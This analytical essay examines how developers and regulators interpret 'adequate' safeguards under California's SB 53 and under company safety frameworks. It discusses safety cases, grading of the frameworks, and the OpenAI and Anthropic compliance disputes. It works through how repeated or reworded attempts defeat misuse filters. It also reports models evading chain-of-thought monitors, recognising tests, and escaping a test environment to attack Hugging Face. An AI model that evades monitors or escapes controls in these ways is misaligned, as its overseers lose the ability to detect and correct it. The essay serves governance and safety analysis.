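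The engineer compares the whole danger with the British limit of 1 in 5,000, or 0.02% a year. The actual chance is sixty times that. The engineer argues that nobody should add to a danger that is already intolerable, much as American air-pollution law requires a large new factory in an area with dirty air to offset its emissions. The engineer therefore concludes that the developer must not release the model, with or without the filter. The analyst objects that ten of the twelve deaths have nothing to do with AI, and that the British limit applies to a single industrial activity rather than to every attack in a country. The engineer replies that even the 0.2-point increase is ten times the limit.

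The lawyer compares the model with a world that has no such models and applies Hand's formula, using a value of $13 million per life, close to the US Department of Transportation's figure. At two expected deaths a year, the expected harm is $26 million, far less than the benefits, so the lawyer would not ban the model. But the filter costs $5 million and would prevent one of those deaths, a harm of $13 million. The lawyer therefore concludes that releasing the model is reasonable only with the filter.

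The analyst uses the same formula and the same value for a life but takes the rival models as given. The model then adds only 0.1 expected deaths, and the filter would prevent half of that, a benefit worth $650,000. The filter costs $5 million, so by this analysis the developer may release the model without it.

The three agree about the model, so more research on it would not settle their disagreement. They need someone to tell them which comparison to make and whether benefits count. The original RAISE Act gave a partial answer. It held a developer responsible for harm caused by a human attacker only if the developer's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, the harm was reasonably foreseeable, and the developer could reasonably have prevented it. The analyst would have argued that 0.01 points is not substantial. The lawyer would have answered that the rivals' conduct does not reduce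 the developer's own contribution.

SB 53 and the amended New York law help the lawyer a little, since a developer can't rely on the fact that rival models provide the same information. But under those laws the lawyer can only ask whether the risk is material and whether the developer followed its own framework. If that framework compares new models with those already on the market, the analyst's answer may prevail.

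## What makes safeguards "adequate"

Safeguards are adequate when they leave no more risk than the person judging them will accept. Deciding whether they are "adequate" therefore raises most of the same questions as deciding what counts as "unreasonable risk". It also raises questions about the safeguards themselves, such as which attackers they have to stop and how to tell whether they work.

SB 53 resolves none of these questions, because it only requires the developer to describe its review. A developer with a lax review could comply by describing it truthfully and carrying it out.

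Under the EU's Code of Practice, the test is whether the remaining risk is "acceptable", so a crude filter may be enough for a model that can do little harm, while an excellent filter may not be enough for a very dangerous one. A lawyer could read California's "adequacy" the same way, or could consider the safeguards alone and ask whether they are as good as other companies'.

### Four judgments in one word

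Anyone who calls a safeguard adequate has to judge whom or what it must stop, how reliably it must work, what evidence is enough to show this, and how much risk may remain.

Safeguards might need to protect against a student working alone, a well-funded laboratory or the model itself. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats malicious users separately from a misaligned model, meaning one that causes harm on its own. The two call for different safeguards, because a filter that blocks questions about viruses does not stop a model from secretly sabotaging its developer's code.

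An invented example shows how the other judgments interact. A developer adds a filter to a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, and in tests the filter stops 99.5% of harmful requests. The product manager calls that adequate, because only one harmful request in 200 gets through. A security engineer points out that an attacker can try 200 times. If every attempt has the same chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

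1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 0.63

or about 63%. The manager is counting requests and the engineer is counting attackers, so they can both accept the test result and still disagree.

The manager could object that the attempts are not independent, since someone who sends the same request 200 times will probably get 200 refusals. The engineer could reply that a determined attacker learns from each refusal and rewords the next request, which could push the chance well above 63%.

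An attacker may need more than one answer to make a weapon. If the attacker needs ten separate answers and makes 200 attempts at each, the chance of getting all ten is about 1% on the same assumptions. With 1,000 attempts at each, it is about 94%. Whether the filter is adequate therefore depends heavily on how soon the developer bans an account that keeps sending harmful requests, and on how easily the attacker can open another.

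The engineer might ask for a filter that gives someone making 200 attempts less than a 1% chance of getting even one answer. It would have to stop about 99.995% of harmful requests, or all but one in 20,000. To be 95% confident that it did, the developer would need about 60,000 tests without a failure, compared with about 600 to show a rate of at least 99.5%. Even then, the result would hold only for attacks like those in the tests.

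The two might still disagree about whether the remaining risk was acceptable. The manager might accept a 1% chance because very few people want to make such a weapon, while the engineer might reject it because one success could kill thousands.

### How three developers decide

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each use a short phrase to decide when safeguards are good enough, and none of the phrases contains a number.

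Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closest to defining "adequate", the word used in California's SB 53. Google will consider a released model's safeguards adequate if the evidence suggests that the added likelihood of harm "has been reduced to an acceptable level". This makes California's term depend on Europe's term, "acceptable", and Google does not say what level is acceptable. Its reviewers may consider factors including how well the safeguards work, how widely Google will release the model, how often people have tried to misuse similar models, and what rival models can do.

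Google also uses "adequate" in the other sense. It may call its protection against model theft adequate if it matches or exceeds the protection comparable models have. Judge Hand rejected this kind of defence in the tugboat case.

OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its staff choose how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and what threshold it must meet. An internal Safety Advisory Group then advises company leaders on whether the safeguards are sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, objected that it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

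OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for California and the EU, also uses "sufficiently minimize", but for risks that include a single incident killing more than 50 people. Safeguards could therefore be sufficient under OpenAI's own policy, which covers disasters that kill thousands, but insufficient under the document it wrote for regulators. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its own policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

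If a model could help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that its developer make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. This recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic itself commits only to keeping its protections at least as strong as its existing ones. It expects these protections to meet the recommendation but says it cannot guarantee this.

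In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put "adequate mitigations" in place before its models reached the next capability level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. Anthropic dropped that approach in February 2026, arguing that if a careful company paused alone, the least careful ones could set the pace. It also stopped listing specific controls for future models, which it had found too rigid. In the new policy, it acknowledges that this flexibility has a drawback, because one company's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". It would prefer outside bodies to decide which arguments are adequate.

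| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding words | "Strong argument" (recommended to the industry) | "Sufficiently minimize" | "Reduced to an acceptable level" |
| Who might make a biological weapon | People with basic training; at a higher threshold, well-resourced teams | "Novice" actors; at a higher threshold, experts | Actors with low to medium resources |
| Effect of weaker safeguards at a rival | The board and a separate trust must approve a decision that relies heavily on this | OpenAI may relax its own safeguards, but must keep them stronger than the rival's | One factor in deciding what is acceptable |
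| Do benefits count? | Yes | Not among the listed factors | Yes, by "balancing safety with innovation" |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, on the advisory group's recommendation | "The appropriate governance function" |

### Where their answers would differ

Suppose a developer's new model can help novices make a known biological weapon, and a rival has already released an equally capable model with hardly any safeguards. The developer wants to use a cheaper, weaker filter than the one on its previous model.

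Google's reviewers could find the cheaper, weaker filter adequate, because the company reasons that releasing a model adds little risk when similar models have few protections. OpenAI could also accept the filter under its exception for rivals' unprotected models, but only after rigorously confirming what the rival had done. Anthropic's promise to maintain its existing protections does not depend on rivals, so using the filter would break that promise unless other measures compensated.

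Google's framework defines its biological threshold by comparison with a world that has no generative AI, but it lets reviewers consider rival models when they judge the safeguards. A model can therefore cross the threshold and still need very few safeguards when compared with its rivals.

Anthropic's policy can be less strict than OpenAI's. Suppose a model would greatly speed up cancer research and has no rival. The developer keeps its existing filter, but some risk remains that nobody can easily remove. Anthropic's policy lets its executives conclude that the benefits justify the risk, as long as the company explains why in a published report. Google could also weigh the benefits. OpenAI's advisory group has to decide whether the safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk, and its list of factors does not include benefits such as faster cancer research.

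The companies would also disagree about a model that helps a well-funded team invent a new biological weapon by replacing a scarce specialist. Anthropic's threshold for this describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates, and Anthropic recommends that developers protect against such teams. Anthropic itself promises only to extend its existing protections to more uses of the model, and does not say that it expects to meet its own recommendation.

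OpenAI would probably place this model at its "Critical" level, which covers models that enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Under its framework, it would have to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would be adequate. Google's reviewers would first have to decide whether a team with millions of dollars has "medium" resources. If they decided it did not, safeguards that failed to stop the team could still pass.

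These comparisons concern the published wording, and the companies may be stricter in practice. But the wording has started to matter for real models. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for hacking and needed stronger safeguards. The 2025 framework had left OpenAI to specify later what safeguards would be enough at that level. Google also has a threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic's table of thresholds has no separate entry for them, but the company can cover other dangers in its risk reports.

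### Safety cases

A safety case sets out, step by step, why a system is safe enough for a particular use and what evidence there is for each step. Google DeepMind (2025) calls it "an assessable argument", and Google requires one before it releases a model that has reached a critical capability level. Anthropic's "strong argument" has much the same purpose.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) describes the arguments that safety cases for frontier AI usually rely on. A developer can argue that the model cannot do the dangerous thing, that safeguards would stop it from causing harm, or that it is unlikely to try. The argument from inability is usually the simplest, but it gets harder to make as models improve. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling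 this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

An argument from safeguards normally relies on several safeguards, because no single filter is reliable enough. In 2024 Anthropic planned four layers: controls on who can use a model, real-time filters, slower monitoring of conversations afterwards, and a process for finding and blocking new ways around the filters. The safety case has to show that the layers together keep the risk low.

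Two reviewers can accept all the evidence for such a case and still reach different conclusions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer properly tests a filter and a monitor separately and finds that the filter misses 0.5% of harmful requests and the monitor misses 10% of those it checks, but never tests whether they fail together. One reviewer assumes that they fail independently, so only one harmful request in 2,000 gets past both (0.005 × 0.1 = 0.0005). The other notices that the developer trained both on similar examples, so a disguise that gets a request past the filter will probably get it past the monitor too. In the worst case, the monitor catches nothing that the filter missed, and one harmful request in 200 gets through.

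The reviewers might also disagree about how far the tests apply outside the laboratory. If 20 paid experts spend two weeks trying to break a filter and fail, one reviewer may take that as strong evidence. The other may think a real attacker would have a year and could buy a working method from someone else. A model that recognises when it is being tested raises a similar doubt about tests of its own behavior. Even if the reviewers agreed on the probability of an attack, they could disagree about whether that probability was acceptable.

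A safety case still has an advantage over a bare statement that "a committee found the safeguards adequate", because a critic can identify the step that fails. For example, a reviewer who doubts that two layers of safeguards are independent can ask for them to be tested together, and the result might settle the point.

But the developer writes the case and chooses much of the evidence, and a long document can make a weak step hard to find. It also matters who reviews the case, which at Google is a body inside the company. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the framework for relying on internal judgment "with limited external accountability".

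Anthropic's external review procedure would reveal more about whether people interpret a standard the same way. Anthropic must give outside reviewers a fuller version of a risk report in some circumstances, including when the public version omits important information about its most capable models. The reviewers publish their view of the reasoning and explain any disagreement with the main claims. If several reviewers did this separately for the same model, their reports would show whether they disagreed about the facts, about what follows from them, or about how much risk is acceptable. However, Anthropic requires only one reviewer, and it may split a report among several so that each reads a different part.

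### Grading the frameworks

Outside researchers have tried to judge the frameworks themselves against common criteria. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) appeared when only four companies had published a framework. It proposed seven criteria and grades from A to F, but did not grade any company.

Stelling and colleagues graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises its decisions. A framework could score from 0% to 100% on each criterion, with 0% if it did not mention the subject. Loose promises such as "we may consider" scored lower than firm ones.

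The scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, OpenAI came second with 33%, Google DeepMind scored 20%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that adopted its rivals' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. No company reached 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and without that definition nobody can say when its safeguards are adequate.

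Stelling and colleagues graded whether a framework commits a company to a process, not how good the process is, so these scores do not show whose safeguards are best. A company could score well for setting a clear threshold even if that threshold were far too high. Anthropic has also since replaced the version of its framework that they graded.

The scores also don't show whether people read the frameworks the same way. One researcher initially scored three of the areas, and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed everything, and the team revised the scores until disagreements "were minimal". The Australian nursing-home study used blind ratings to measure how often raters working separately gave the same score, but Stelling and colleagues report no such measure.

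Small differences of judgment could change the ranking. The scale jumps from 25% for a criterion that a framework "partially" addresses to 50% for one it "moderately" addresses, and Stelling and colleagues accept that reasonable graders might draw that line differently. If a second grader chose 50% instead of 25% on criteria that carry a fifth of the total weight, the company's score would rise by five points. That would lift xAI from 16% to 21%, level with Meta in fourth place.

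The researchers disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped to write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third with 24%. That does not show bias, but it is a good reason for another team to repeat the grading. The researchers made this possible by publishing their reasons and supporting quotations for all 780 scores.

Other graders have ranked some of the companies differently. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while the AI Lab Watch project gave Meta only 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues explain that AI Lab Watch also counted things like safety research, whereas they counted only what the frameworks promise. If so, the two sets of graders were measuring different things, and we can't tell from their scores whether they would agree about the same text.

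The graders' comments on wording may be more useful to an enforcer than their scores, because they show which promises would be hard to enforce. Most of the companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" to describe how they would make important decisions, including whether to pause development. Many frameworks also did not specify who would make the final decision.

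## Disputes over what developers' own safety frameworks require

Developers' loosely worded promises caused disputes in 2026. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by failing to follow its own safety framework. METR, which had access to some of Anthropic's internal data, said Anthropic had understated how much AI was accelerating its research.

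The Midas Project and OpenAI disagreed in February about what a clause meant, and in September about whether OpenAI had kept a promise to rate its models. METR and Anthropic disagreed mainly about facts. California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI, but under older, more general laws.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and "in conjunction with"

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February. It was the first model the company treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025. A model reaches that level if it removes obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by carrying out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target.

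OpenAI uses a table to set out what follows from a High rating, with columns for the capability, the risk it creates and the safeguards. For cybersecurity, the safeguards column requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment", meaning wide use inside the company. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from causing harm on its own initiative. The column does not mention autonomy.

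In the risk column, OpenAI explains that a model able to get around the company's technical controls could, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", undermine OpenAI's handling of every other risk. Long-range autonomy means the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

The Midas Project argued that the High rating was enough to trigger the safeguards and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place (Nolan, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only if a model also had long-range autonomy, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, OpenAI had already called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and set out the "intended meaning". Nathan Calvin,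 general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, responded, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

OpenAI's reading has some support in the table. Each row pairs risks with safeguards, and the only risk in this row that comes from the model itself depends on autonomy. Requiring protection against a danger that can't yet arise would be odd. But OpenAI put other conditions in the safeguards column, where it limited one set of safeguards to internal deployment and another to external deployment. If it had wanted autonomy to be a condition too, it would probably have said so there.

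In a separate table on long-range autonomy, OpenAI lists as a "potential response" requiring a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High or Critical in any category. That suggests OpenAI was considering autonomy and cyber abilities together. But it also makes the requirement in the cybersecurity row partly redundant on OpenAI's reading, because an autonomous model with High cyber abilities would need such a report anyway. Lawyers usually prefer a reading that gives every provision an effect.

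Another passage supports the critics' reading more clearly. OpenAI lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims it can use to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are sufficient. This suggests that a model's lack of autonomy is one way to meet the requirement, so OpenAI would have to demonstrate it, whereas on OpenAI's reading the requirement applies only after someone establishes that the model is autonomous.

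At least one outsider had read the table much as the Midas Project did. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* lists misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment among the consequences of a High cyber rating, but qualifies this with "probably". One reader is limited evidence, although that reader was summarising the whole framework rather than arguing about GPT-5.3-Codex. The critics' reading seems more natural, but the table is less clear than Calvin suggested.

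People who accepted OpenAI's reading could still disagree about whether the model was autonomous. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust tests for autonomy and relied on substitutes. In outside testing, the model solved none of the challenges in one set of multi-stage attacks from the security firm Irregular. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours.

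OpenAI had treated the model as High for cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out. If it had been equally cautious about autonomy, it might have needed the safeguards even on its own reading of the framework. OpenAI also acknowledged that its monitoring of internal use, which reviewed activity only afterwards, would not be "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks". On the critics' reading, OpenAI's defence would therefore depend heavily on showing that the model lacked autonomy.

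OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group supported the company's judgment about autonomy. Only the attorney general could seek a penalty under SB 53, and a court would then have to interpret the table. The court might also have to decide whether the Preparedness Framework was the document that SB 53 made binding in February, because OpenAI named a different document in May.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. OpenAI said it would make future versions of the framework more explicit about what it meant.

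In July, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that the attack had renewed questions about whether OpenAI had complied with the same safeguard requirement. The attack showed that a model could escape the company's controls during internal work, which is the danger described in the risk column. However, it involved different models and can't show what OpenAI meant in 2025.

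### The missing risk tiers

In May, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework and named it as the company's framework for SB 53. It covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model.

By September, OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a risk tier for any of them, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). The Midas Project alleged at least three violations of SB 53. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said that companies are free to choose their own rules but then have to follow them.

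Forlini describes OpenAI's framework as promising a tier from one to three in every category, but OpenAI promised less than that. It defined tiers for only three of the four categories and called its approach to manipulation "exploratory". It said it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It also promised to publish "details of these assessments" when a model launches, but did not say the details would include a tier. OpenAI could therefore argue that it assigned tiers privately, or that assigning them was not practicable.

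Other wording supports the Midas Project's position. OpenAI wrote, without qualification, that when deciding whether to accept a remaining risk, "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". SB 53 also requires a large developer to publish a summary of the results of its catastrophic-risk assessments. If OpenAI assessed a model by assigning it a tier, a summary that left out the tier would omit the main result.

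OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance. It called the Preparedness Framework, under which it had published evaluations of the same models, the "foundation" of its approach. OpenAI had already described the newer document at launch as applying relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework to specific legal obligations. The two frameworks overlap only in part, so how far this answers the complaint depends on the category.

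| Category | Tiers in the Frontier Governance Framework | Matching levels in the Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Three | High matches Tier 2 and Critical matches Tier 3, in almost the same words |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Three | The same match, but only for biological and chemical threats |
| Loss of control | Three, mostly described as exploratory | None, though both documents cover AI that improves itself |
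| Harmful manipulation | None defined | None |

Leaving out Astra's tier hid very little about cybersecurity. OpenAI rated Astra Critical in that category, so anyone who compares the definitions can work out that it belongs in Tier 3.

For loss of control, a Tier 2 model can "reliably evade detection" by several methods, including monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that models of Astra's class could evade such monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly in tests that instructed them to try. Because OpenAI didn't publish a tier for loss of control, a reader can't tell whether the company considers that reliable enough for Tier 2.

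This dispute comes closest to a simple question of whether a company kept its promise. If OpenAI had written "we will publish a tier in each category at launch", anyone could have checked by reading the system card. Without that wording, the Midas Project can show that the tiers are missing, but it still has to show that OpenAI promised to publish them.

California's attorney general and the EU's AI Office could each interpret the document, because OpenAI also uses it as the public summary of its safety framework under the EU's Code of Practice. They could disagree about when assigning a tier is "practicable". Neither had publicly settled the question when Forlini reported the allegation on September 14, and Forlini found it unclear why OpenAI had published no tiers.

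### How much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold applies whether the company has observed the acceleration or only expects it.

METR published an assessment of that acceleration on November 5, 2026. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably explained most of the change. In a separate review, METR found that Anthropic had understated the acceleration in its August risk report.

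Anthropic announced on November 10 that it had met the threshold. The announcement was in an amended S-1, which companies file with US securities regulators before selling shares to the public. Anthropic said it based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

Because the policy covers both observed and expected progress, METR and Anthropic could agree that the threshold applied in November while disagreeing about how much acceleration had already happened. That disagreement matters for the August report, however. If the acceleration was already large enough by then, Anthropic may have met its threshold months before it said so, and anything the policy requires once the threshold is met should have started sooner.

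More data might settle how fast the models were improving, but people would still have to decide what to measure. If the rate of progress has doubled on well-specified tasks but has not changed on vaguer ones, such as choosing which research question to pursue, then progress is twice as fast counting only the well-specified tasks and 1.5 times as fast giving both kinds equal weight. Someone who weights them equally may not think that Anthropic has crossed its threshold.

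METR can publish its disagreement but cannot make Anthropic correct a report. California's attorney general could act if the August report contained a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, but Anthropic could reply that it made the statement reasonably and in good faith. Securities regulators and investors could challenge the S-1 statement if it was misleading. They would ask what mattered to someone buying shares, which may have little to do with what the safety policy required.

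Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers accelerate. There may be a good safety reason for the redactions, but they leave the public to choose between METR's judgment and Anthropic's without seeing much of what they disagree about. By contrast, The Midas Project could quote OpenAI's published documents freely but couldn't see what had happened inside the company.

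### What California's attorney general has done

In August, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and he served a subpoena on September 29, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). His office also said it was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law.

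California Attorney General Bonta announced a lawsuit against OpenAI on November 16. The cover page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The opening paragraphs allege that OpenAI misled the public about its precautions and "failed to comply with its own internal policies", but they do not name the policies or interpret the cybersecurity table or the promise about tiers.

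SB 53 could still become part of the case. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and a plaintiff can often prove that a practice was unlawful by showing that it violated another statute. But Bonta could also win without a ruling on either framework. If a court found that OpenAI had promised the public constant oversight of its tests and had not provided it, the court would not need to decide whether a High rating triggers misalignment safeguards.

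Four days before Bonta's announcement, Public Citizen and three other advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same law, in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). The groups want a court order rather than penalties. If private groups used that law to try to enforce a safety framework, the developers would probably object that SB 53 leaves enforcement to the attorney general.

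A developer can learn from Bonta's suit that he takes the safety of internal testing seriously, but much less about how he would interpret an ambiguous phrase in its own framework.

### A legal text written by the firm it binds

In February, OpenAI could tell the public what it had meant by the table in its own safety framework, whereas a company subject to an ordinary statute has to work out what lawmakers meant. OpenAI's explanation may be useful evidence, since the table's drafters know what they were trying to require, but they also work for the company that would pay the penalty.

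American courts have faced a similar problem with agencies that interpret their own regulations. For decades, courts usually deferred to the agency's reading. Critics objected that this encouraged agencies to write vague rules and decide later what they meant. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Supreme Court kept the practice but limited it to rules that remain genuinely ambiguous after a court has tried to interpret them. It also warned against deferring to a reading that an agency adopts merely to defend itself. A developer has a weaker claim to deference than an agency because it has no public duty to apply the rule impartially.

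Records from before a dispute are better evidence of intent than statements made during it. OpenAI promised in its Preparedness Framework to document reports to the Safety Advisory Group and the group's decisions and reasoning. If records from 2025 showed that staff treated autonomy as a condition for requiring misalignment safeguards, OpenAI's account would be much more convincing. If they showed that staff planned those safeguards for any model rated High, OpenAI's "clarification" would look like a change to the framework.

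Outsiders can't see those records, and even an enforcer may struggle to get them. Bonta accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation of the hacking incidents, saying the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

There is also a good argument that private intentions should not matter much. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish their frameworks so that people outside the company can see what it has promised. Those people can't rely on a condition that only the drafters knew about. But it would be harsh to punish a company for breaking a requirement that its staff sincerely read differently, if the wording reasonably allowed their reading. The law's good-faith exception covers statements, but does not expressly excuse a failure to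 follow the framework.

Two legal principles conflict here. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, because that party could have made it clearer. They are also reluctant to penalise anyone under a requirement too unclear to give fair warning. In most penalty cases both principles would favour the defendant, because the state wrote the unclear text, but under SB 53 the defendant wrote it. OpenAI's admission that its wording was ambiguous would therefore support a fair-warning defence, but it would also give a court reason to interpret the wording against OpenAI.

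The first argument seems stronger when the company could easily have fixed the problem. OpenAI could have added "if the model also has long-range autonomy" to the safeguards column before it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project similarly argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

Calling a change a clarification can affect how a company's past conduct is judged, as well as its future duties. Suppose a company's staff begin using a new model widely on January 10, without safeguards that the framework appears to require. On February 5 the company says in a published note that the requirement never covered such models. If the note only clarifies the framework, the company did nothing wrong in January. If it amends the framework, the company may have been in breach for 26 days, which gives it a reason to call the note a clarification.

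SB 53 lets developers amend their frameworks, but OpenAI put its February explanation in a system card and left changes to the framework's wording for a later version. Someone who read only the framework would not have known about the condition OpenAI said it contained.

OpenAI's legal department also has considerable control over the company's newer document, because it oversees updates and determines which ones are required. A board committee oversees material updates, and the published reasons for them provide a useful public record. But the department that would defend OpenAI in a dispute over the document's wording also helps decide whether to keep that wording.

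Companies may respond to these disputes by promising less. Stelling and colleagues point out that new laws increasingly treat safety frameworks as tools of "external accountability", which gives companies a reason to word them carefully. OpenAI wrote the cybersecurity table five months before California enacted SB 53, and used the plain word "require". In the Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to meet legal requirements, it promised tiers only "where appropriate and practicable". A careful lawyer would have advised the softer wording, though two documents can't prove that the law caused it.

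## Whether meanings can be shared while the science is unsettled

People can share the meaning of a word before they know which things it applies to. Doctors understood "poisonous" long before they knew which industrial chemicals were poisonous. A developer and an enforcer could likewise agree on what makes safeguards adequate while they are unsure whether a particular model's safeguards qualify.

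Unsettled science still makes agreement harder. The developer and the enforcer have few accepted tests or past cases they can use to explain what they mean, and they can easily mistake a disagreement about the evidence for one about the law.

### Meaning, fact and value

A disagreement about compliance can be about meaning (what counts as meeting the requirement), fact (what the model and its safeguards do) or value (how much harm people should accept, and for what benefits). The February argument over OpenAI's cybersecurity table was mainly about meaning. METR and Anthropic's disagreement over how much AI was accelerating research was mainly about fact.

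Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Politico that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in exchange for broad access to AI (Linford, 2026, *Altman sets AI's harm threshold as checking moves outward*). This is a value judgment, so a critic could accept all of Altman's forecasts and still reject the trade-off.

Giving both sides the same evidence helps to separate the three. Suppose a company analyst thinks a filter for dangerous requests is adequate and a state official thinks it is not. The analyst has seen company tests in which the filter stopped 98% of such requests, and the official has seen outside tests in which it stopped 90%. If they agree once both have seen all the results, their disagreement was about fact. Such disagreements may be common, since half of those between raters in the Australian nursing-home study arose because the raters had collected different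 information.

If they still disagree, each can write the requirement they would want, without using the word "adequate". If both write "the filter must stop 95% of dangerous requests", they disagree only about meaning, that is, whether the present law already requires this. If the analyst writes 85% and the official writes 95%, they probably disagree about value, such as how much inconvenience to ordinary users the extra protection is worth. But the analyst may also believe that fewer people want to misuse the model, in which case they need to compare evidence again.

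Ziosi and colleagues sort the open problems in managing frontier AI risk into three categories: a lack of scientific consensus, conflicts with established risk-management frameworks, and poor implementation of agreed practices. The first is largely disagreement about facts, the second can be disagreement about meaning, and the third is not disagreement. No category is specifically for disagreements about values, so someone using them could mistake a dispute about how much risk to accept for a gap in the research.

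### The case for starting with principles

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that governments begin with principles for frontier AI and probably move towards detailed rules over time. Under this approach, governments would at first require developers to meet broad standards, such as reducing risks "to an acceptable level". Regulators and independent third parties would closely watch how developers comply, perhaps by reviewing a safety case before each release or even basing officials permanently in developers' offices. The paper also recommends that governments urgently build up their own expertise.

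Schuett and colleagues would still write some detailed rules from the start, for instance on what information developers must report. They would leave methods of preventing misuse mostly to developers, because the best techniques will probably change. Their recommendations rest on seven assumptions.

| Assumption | How it supports the proposal | Does it depend on shared reading? |
|---|---|---|
| A. Nobody understands the risks well, and they change quickly | Detailed rules would soon go out of date | No, but it makes a shared reading harder to reach |
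| B. Many safety practices are new | Governments don't yet know which practices to prescribe | No, but it leaves readers few agreed examples |
| C. Developers are best placed to invent safety practices | Principles leave them free to do so | Partly, because they need to know what they are aiming for |
| D. Developers' incentives differ from the public interest | Regulators need to watch them closely | No, but it gives developers a reason to read principles in their own favour |
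| E. Regulators lack expertise and information | Developers should do the work of finding good practices | No, but regulators may come to rely on developers' readings |
| F. Regulators can judge companies' practices better than they can write detailed rules | Regulators can review what developers propose | Yes, for the final verdict |
| G. Developers can handle regulatory uncertainty | They can operate under broad standards | No, it makes the lack of a shared reading easier to bear |

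Assumptions A and B create the main difficulty. Schuett and colleagues favour principles because the risks are unclear and the safety practices are new, but those conditions also give people the least shared basis for interpreting a principle. Officials and developers largely lack the common training and visible cases that the Australian inspectors had.

Assumption F depends most on shared interpretation. Schuett and colleagues argue that it is much easier to assess whether safety practices are adequate than to specify them. A mathematics teacher can often check a proof they could not have found, but the teacher and the pupil agree about what makes a proof valid. An official can spot a missing test or a faulty inference in a safety case without agreeing with the developer about what "acceptable" means. But the official needs a standard to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and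 the developer can predict that decision only if it knows roughly what the standard is.

Assumption G is plausible for companies that can afford good lawyers and the occasional unnecessary safeguard. It accounts less for the public, who will suffer some of the harm if a developer interprets "acceptable" too loosely and nobody corrects it before an accident.

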